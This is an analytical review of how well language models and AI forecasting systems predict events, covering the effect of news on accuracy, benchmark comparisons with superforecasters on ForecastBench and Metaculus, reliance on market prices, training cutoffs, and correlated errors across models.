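A forecaster who uses information well should on average gain from having more of it. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 yes-or-no questions about events in the first seven months of 2025, first without news and then with up to ten extracts from articles published before each question appeared. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each category had 25 questions, so the four models gave 100 answers in each:

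| Category | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 |
| Finance | 47 | 59 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 |
| All | 382 of 600 | 373 of 600 |

News improved forecasts in finance and sports but worsened them in entertainment and technology. Overall, GPT-5, the newest of the four models, answered five more questions correctly with news, while the other three each answered three to six fewer correctly. With so few questions, differences of this size could be due to chance.

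The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. One model correctly answered that the S&P 500 would not be above 6,050 on 13 June, but changed its answer after reading about record highs. Another treated headlines about a possible 150% tariff on China as if the decision were nearly made. A third correctly took "MATS" to be an academic programme until it read articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show.

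Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but some of them are impossible. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly without news. Even the worst probabilities consistent with those answers would give a score of 0.34, but they report 0.40. Their program may have treated confidence in "no" as the probability of "yes".

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested two small models from 2024 on 500 questions and found a clearer problem. News articles worsened Qwen2.5-7B's Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250. The articles made the model slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but raised its average forecast from 33% to 49%, when only 15% of the events happened. The more articles it received, the higher its forecasts were.

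News made the forecasts worse mostly by increasing their upward bias. The average forecast was 18 points too high without news and 34 points too high with it. The square of this bias rose from 0.032 to 0.116, which accounts for about nine tenths of the increase in the Brier score. Anyone with a record of earlier forecasts could have noticed the bias and lowered new forecasts to correct for it. An instruction to consider how often such events usually happen, combined with a stricter choice of articles, reduced the score to 0.184, which was still worse than without news.

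### Judging whether a market has overreacted

Language models might help correct overreaction if they could recognize it in others. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, tested this with "decision models", language models that return probabilities for fixed questions instead of writing text. They gave each model the day's news about an S&P 500 company and the change in its share price, and the model judged whether the change was too small or too large. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before unlocking the test data, which covered January to July 2026.

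Their main regression was

next week's move = a + b × (move that the news justified, according to the model) + c × (actual move that day).

If the model could distinguish justified moves from excessive ones, b should be positive, because justified moves last, and c should be negative, because the excess reverses. For the model that Dehkordi and colleagues fine-tuned on earlier news and returns, b was −0.04 and c −0.02 over 17,188 cases, and neither differed significantly from zero. One commercial model classified 5,021 cases as underreactions, but on average those prices didn't catch up over the next 20 trading days.

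The models may have failed because many investors follow these companies closely, leaving hardly any predictable errors in their share prices. Two other results are clearer evidence of a fault in the models. The models' judgments of a price move depended on the size of the move they had just seen, and the commercial models' stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 21 to 36 percentage points on average.

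The fine-tuned model's forecasts also did worse in the final, locked test than before it. The daily correlation between its ranking of companies by expected move and their ranking by actual move averaged 0.065 in the last quarter of 2025, but only 0.020 in 2026. Without the locked test, the researchers might have reported the higher figure.

### Human text, training objectives and noise

Gao and colleagues argue that Qwen3-32B inherited its bias from people. Its training text probably included many articles and forum posts by people who expected recent trends to continue, and the people who rated its answers may have shared that expectation. The similarity to the human results supports this explanation but isn't conclusive, because a rule that always predicts no change also overreacts most at low persistence. The machine-learning programs that Frank and colleagues trained on company earnings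 also overreacted when forecasting two years ahead, without learning from human writing.

Language models can reproduce human expectations. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 answer a survey about the US economy in the role of particular chief financial officers, and its answers matched the real ones reasonably well. The model's answers varied less than the officers' did. Their spread was about 75% of the human spread in a typical quarter, and only 26% among officers whose earlier answers the model had not received. But the model was asked to imitate particular people, and it would not necessarily rely on the same beliefs when a user asks for its own best forecast.

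Bini and colleagues found that more advanced models reproduced human errors more faithfully on questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, but less faithfully on questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly rational on all ten belief questions, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly rational on two. One might not expect this improvement if models simply copied people. The researchers suggest that human ratings make a model's preferences more human, while more data and computing power help it learn how the world behaves. However, some of these questions are famous, so the larger models may have memorized the published answers.

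Even a model that learns perfectly could reproduce a human error because of its training objective. Suppose 70% of commentators predict a fourth good month after three good ones, but a fourth follows only half the time. A model trained to predict what commentators write should give "another good month" a probability of 70%, while a model trained to predict the event should give it 50%. Training on outcomes removes this conflict, although the stock-return test shows that it can introduce other errors.

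Random errors can also look like overreaction. If a model added them to otherwise perfect forecasts of a series with no persistence, its coefficient would be about −0.5, even though it gave the latest value no weight. Qwen3-32B's coefficients alone cannot rule out this explanation, but its stock forecasts can, because they rose with the latest return. Random errors also cannot explain the results for the smaller models that Bini and colleagues tested, because those models' forecasts followed the latest value too closely. Averaging many forecasts from the same model would cancel random errors but not this kind of extrapolation.

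## AI forecasting systems on live questions

By late 2026 the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Developers build these systems by adding a program to a language model such as Claude or ChatGPT. The program makes the model search the news, splits the work among several copies and combines their forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which FutureSearch's system estimated the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Its forecast of 7% took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. Preseen's rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Nobody will know until 2040 how good these forecasts were, and they could be close because all three share a mistake.

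### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Testing a forecasting system on past events is risky, because the model may have learned the outcome in training or may find it while searching. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that avoids this problem by asking only about future events. Every two weeks it issues a new set of questions, and developers have 24 hours to submit forecasts. Half the questions are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The rest are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly published figures. One might ask whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. In the first comparison, in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model.

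The organization that runs the benchmark changed its verdict in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading one, from the company Cassi AI, works in stages:

1. It breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them.
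2. It retrieves recent material and filters out whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several models each make a forecast.
4. Another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final number.

If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. These results cannot prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, since a small real difference would be hard to detect. The Institute accepts that its results are more consistent with parity than with AI being more accurate.

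### Human scores from 2024

The superforecasters in the comparison answered only once, in July 2024. The Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare their scores with those of systems that answered other questions later, and it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the participants also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It says superforecasters are more accurate when they discuss questions in teams, as they normally do.

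ForecastBench also favours the humans in one respect, because it uses the superforecasters' median forecast, and a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* thought it unfair to compare a crowd of people with a single model. This objection applies less to the comparison with Cassi's system, which combines several models.

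The Institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December. Alexander (2026) reviewed the field in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November, after talking to people at the Institute, and still cited the July report as his evidence from ForecastBench.

Better evidence comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, where ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer some of the same questions as the bots in the same season. Good Judgment pointed out that the Pros had always won by a large margin. In 2026 the margin almost disappeared. The table shows the average score of a team of leading bots against the Pro team, where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the Pros did better.

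| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros' lead over the bot team was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons but in neither of the last two. The 95% interval for spring runs from −4.9 to +2.4, so the Pros may still have been somewhat better. Metaculus picked the bot team using results on questions that the Pros did not answer, so a bot could not get onto the team through lucky answers on the shared questions. The best individual forecasters are still human, as nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring and four did in summer.

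Bots also do well in the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete directly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held first place and five of the top ten places on 20 August 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, so luck matters a lot. Only two people from the spring top ten were also in the top ten midway through the summer.

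All this applies to ordinary questions about whether something will happen. About a year before Alexander's review, the Institute found that AI was significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### What the market price contributes

For each market question, ForecastBench shows participants the original platform's price, or the crowd's forecast if the platform has no trading, from ten days before forecasts are due. Participants could submit that number unchanged. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), compared their accuracy with the market's, using 423,396 forecasts on questions with known outcomes. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate.

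Those counts are corrected for the number of tests. Without a correction, a 95% interval will wrongly show 2.5% of forecasters beating the market when they are exactly as good as it is. Uncorrected, 437 entries were clearly worse than the market. That leaves 90 that might be equal to it, and chance alone should make about two of those look better. Two did, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. But people had been arguing about these two before Dominus did the analysis, and someone who had tested only them would have found fairly good evidence that both beat the market (p = 0.004 and 0.017). The result therefore shows that a search through hundreds of entries cannot reliably identify who beats the market, but it doesn't rule out that someone can.

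The scores compare forecasts with the price on the day they were due, although Dominus says the comparison is with the price that forecasters saw. The due-date price is ten days newer and slightly more accurate, so a forecaster who copied the displayed price would have scored worse than the due-date price. The displayed price is an easier standard, but 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard still did no better than it.

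ForecastBench runs its own basic models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. Converting the benchmark's index back into squared errors, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, gives:

| Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Basic models without the price | 0.235 |
| Basic models with the price | 0.102 |
| The price on display | 0.085 |
| The price on the due date | 0.077 |
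| Superforecasters' median | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 0.055 |

Without the market price, the basic models' forecasts on these questions were almost useless. Their forecasts improved enormously when the models were given the price, but the models' adjustments made it less accurate on average, so they would have done better to submit the price unchanged.

An AI forecasting system can sensibly start from a consensus such as a market price, because the price combines what many traders know. But a system that stays near the price also repeats the traders' mistakes. If the market moves only half as far as the news justifies, the system's forecast will be wrong in the same direction. A client who can already see the price also learns little from such a forecast.

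A system can be useful even if it is less accurate than the market. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did worse than the consensus on heavily traded markets, but combining the two gave better forecasts than the consensus alone. Suppose the market typically misses the true probability by 10 points and the system by 15, and their errors are uncorrelated. A weighted average that gives the system 31% of the weight would typically miss by 8.3 points. The benefit shrinks as the errors become more correlated, and once the correlation reaches 0.67 (10/15), the best weight for the system is zero.

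The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. By Good Judgment's account, the system matched the market's accuracy, and it cited market-based trackers as a main input in its written reasoning. Before the rate cut of September 2025, superforecasters kept their probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s and the system's dipped below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but this is weak evidence of better judgement, because when an event happens, a 90% forecast has a squared error of only 0.01, compared with zero for a 100% forecast.

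### Why resemblance does not prove copying

Good Judgment also cites the Institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had correlations above 0.95, and nine of those were above 0.99.

A high correlation with market prices can be reached without close agreement on the uncertain questions, because about half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%. Suppose a quarter of prices are 3%, a quarter 97%, a quarter 30% and a quarter 70%. A forecaster who never sees the prices but recognizes the nearly settled questions matches the market on those. If the forecaster typically differs from the market by 10 points on the others, the correlation is still 0.98.

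Two forecasters can also arrive at the same number by reading the same news. A system whose forecasts match the price on the due date might have adjusted the older price it was given or looked up the live one. Outside developers don't publish their instructions, so Dominus draws no conclusion about how their systems produced their forecasts.

The paired runs are much better evidence. Removing the market price from the basic models' instructions changed their accuracy greatly, so those models used it. Nobody has published the same experiment for Cassi's system. The superforecasters also had the price, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

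### Knowledge that ends at a training cutoff

A model's trained knowledge stops at a cutoff date and stays fixed until the developer trains it further. This resembles sticky information, but in that theory part of the panel is always current. Models released at about the same time tend to have similar cutoffs, so they go out of date together, and averaging their forecasts does not add the missing news.

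Models forecast less accurately as their knowledge gets older. On Daily Oracle, a benchmark that turns each day's news into questions, models' accuracy declined over four years by about 21% on true-or-false questions and 11% on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models relevant articles reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate how hard questions are once the model is more than a year past its knowledge cutoff.

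In a live test, the system in *AIA Forecaster* depended heavily on search. On 64 market questions in August 2025, its Brier score was 0.100 with search, close to the market's, and about 0.36 without it. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so without search the model was making confident errors. Outdated knowledge can easily cause such errors. If a share cost $100 at the model's training cutoff and costs $160 now, a model relying on the old price might give a 3% chance that it will be above $150 next month.

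With search, the same model apparently gave up most of its outdated beliefs, since its forecasts came so close to the market's. The remaining failures are often cruder than holding on to an old view. Bot builders report that their systems sometimes mistake an open question for one already decided and submit a near-certain answer. In laboratory tests, too, models usually gave new evidence too much weight.

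AI progress may be an exception, since much of a model's training data about AI describes weaker systems. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, but it solved one. People have no training cutoff and made the same mistake, so old training data cannot be the whole explanation.

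None of this evidence cleanly distinguishes a model that fails to find the news from one that finds it but gives it too little weight. Researchers could test this by giving the same articles to two versions of a model that differ only in their training cutoff and comparing how much each version's forecasts change.

### How much more search and reasoning help

Money, time and the size of the model's context (the amount of text it can take into account at once) also limit how much it can read and reason for each forecast. This resembles rational inattention, except that the developer or customer, rather than the forecaster, usually decides where to stop.

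Metaculus ran several models on its spring 2026 questions with the same instructions and news service. It ran some of the models at two levels of reasoning effort. The scores measure accuracy relative to Metaculus's other bots, and higher is better.

| Model | Default effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 8.9 |

Both models scored better with more reasoning, but the 95% intervals extend roughly three points either side of each score and overlap. GPT-5.1 at high effort scored 11.3, well above the newer GPT-5.2, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. Because the models answered nearly the same questions, comparing their scores question by question could show more reliably than overlapping intervals whether the differences are real.

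The evidence on search comes mostly from comparing bots that scored well with bots that didn't. In a survey of 39 bot builders after Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, those who used more sources of research tended to score higher (the correlation was 0.42). Prize winners made about 28 calls to a language model per question, against 7 for the others. Builders who spend more may also be better at everything else, so these figures don't show how much an extra search improves a forecast. It is more informative to compare a complete system with the plain model inside it. Astral Codex Ten reports Metaculus's estimate that a good forecasting program adds as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Several people in the field thought that was too low. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, more recently estimated that general-purpose models are about six months behind the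 specialized systems.

How a system handles what it has read also seems to matter. On 400 past ForecastBench questions, one system kept a short summary of its evidence and current probability, and revised it after every search instead of letting the retrieved text accumulate. The summary helped almost as much as web access did. If that holds more widely, part of what limits these systems is how well they organize information, and more searching would not remove that limit.

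Some forecasting errors would remain no matter how much was spent on preventing them. In August 2026, researchers gave leading models detailed dossiers on the matches of a football tournament. The models' accuracy depended on how unequal the teams were, not on how much information the dossiers contained. The models did worst on the closest matches, even though those had the most detailed dossiers. Matches between equal teams may be unpredictable.

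### Errors that models share

Averaging forecasts removes errors only if they differ. For squared errors the arithmetic is exact:

error of the average = average error of the members − spread of the members around their average.

If two models' forecasts for an event are 60% and 80% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, and the difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two forecasts. If both forecasts had been 70%, averaging them would not have reduced the error.

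*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how similar three models' forecasting errors are. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 past Metaculus questions without search. Their errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference to these correlations.

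If n forecasters are equally accurate and every pair of errors has correlation r, averaging them leaves a share

1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r

of the error variance. With three forecasters and r = 0.77, the mean of Spiro's three correlations, 85% remains, and even an unlimited number of such models would still leave 77%. With r = 0.2, a typical value in human crowds by Spiro's account, three forecasters would leave 47%.

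Part of the 0.77 correlation between the models' errors comes from the unpredictability of the events, so Spiro goes too far in concluding that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise. If two forecasters both correctly say 30%, they will both be off by 70 points if the event happens and by 30 if it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 1 even though neither has made a mistake. The Metaculus community's squared error on these questions was 0.084, and the models averaged about 0.175. Treating the community's error as the unavoidable part gives a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' avoidable errors. This figure is rough, because the community also made avoidable mistakes and had news that the models lacked, but it suggests that the models shared many real mistakes as well as bad luck.

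All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts cannot cancel this error because all three err in the same direction. The *AIA Forecaster* system includes a statistical correction for such biases.

The models in Spiro's study are old, and better models are not necessarily more diverse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Agreement was higher between accurate models and between models from the same developer.

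Newer models also resemble each other on real forecasting questions. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, gave 113 Metaculus questions from 2025 to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller model they had trained for forecasting. They tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the five models. The best mix took two forecasts from the model they had trained and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Leaving out Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, although Grok was only third in accuracy on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other.

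This result is in-sample, so the best mix would probably do somewhat worse on new questions. The gains are small in any case.

Complete forecasting systems showed the same limit in Metaculus's tournaments. In spring 2026, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In summer, the ten best bots scored −0.3 as a team, while a team of all 274 scored −12.1. If the bots' errors had been unbiased and independent, the team of 274 would have been extremely accurate even with many weak members. In the football test, the models agreed far more often than they were right, so a majority vote did not improve accuracy.

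The problem extends beyond language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines combined forecasts of infectious disease. Averaging the forecasts improved accuracy by 34%, but it could have improved accuracy by 97% if their errors had been independent and unbiased.

Shared errors could also spread to the markets. If traders ask the same few models for advice, and developers feed market prices back into those models, the price will no longer be an independent check. Spiro looked for early signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Over the following months, the human forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models would have given, but only about as much as expected from both moving towards the truth. The remaining influence was indistinguishable from zero. With so few questions, though, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting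 an effect as small as the one it estimated, and hardly anyone was using language models to forecast at the time.
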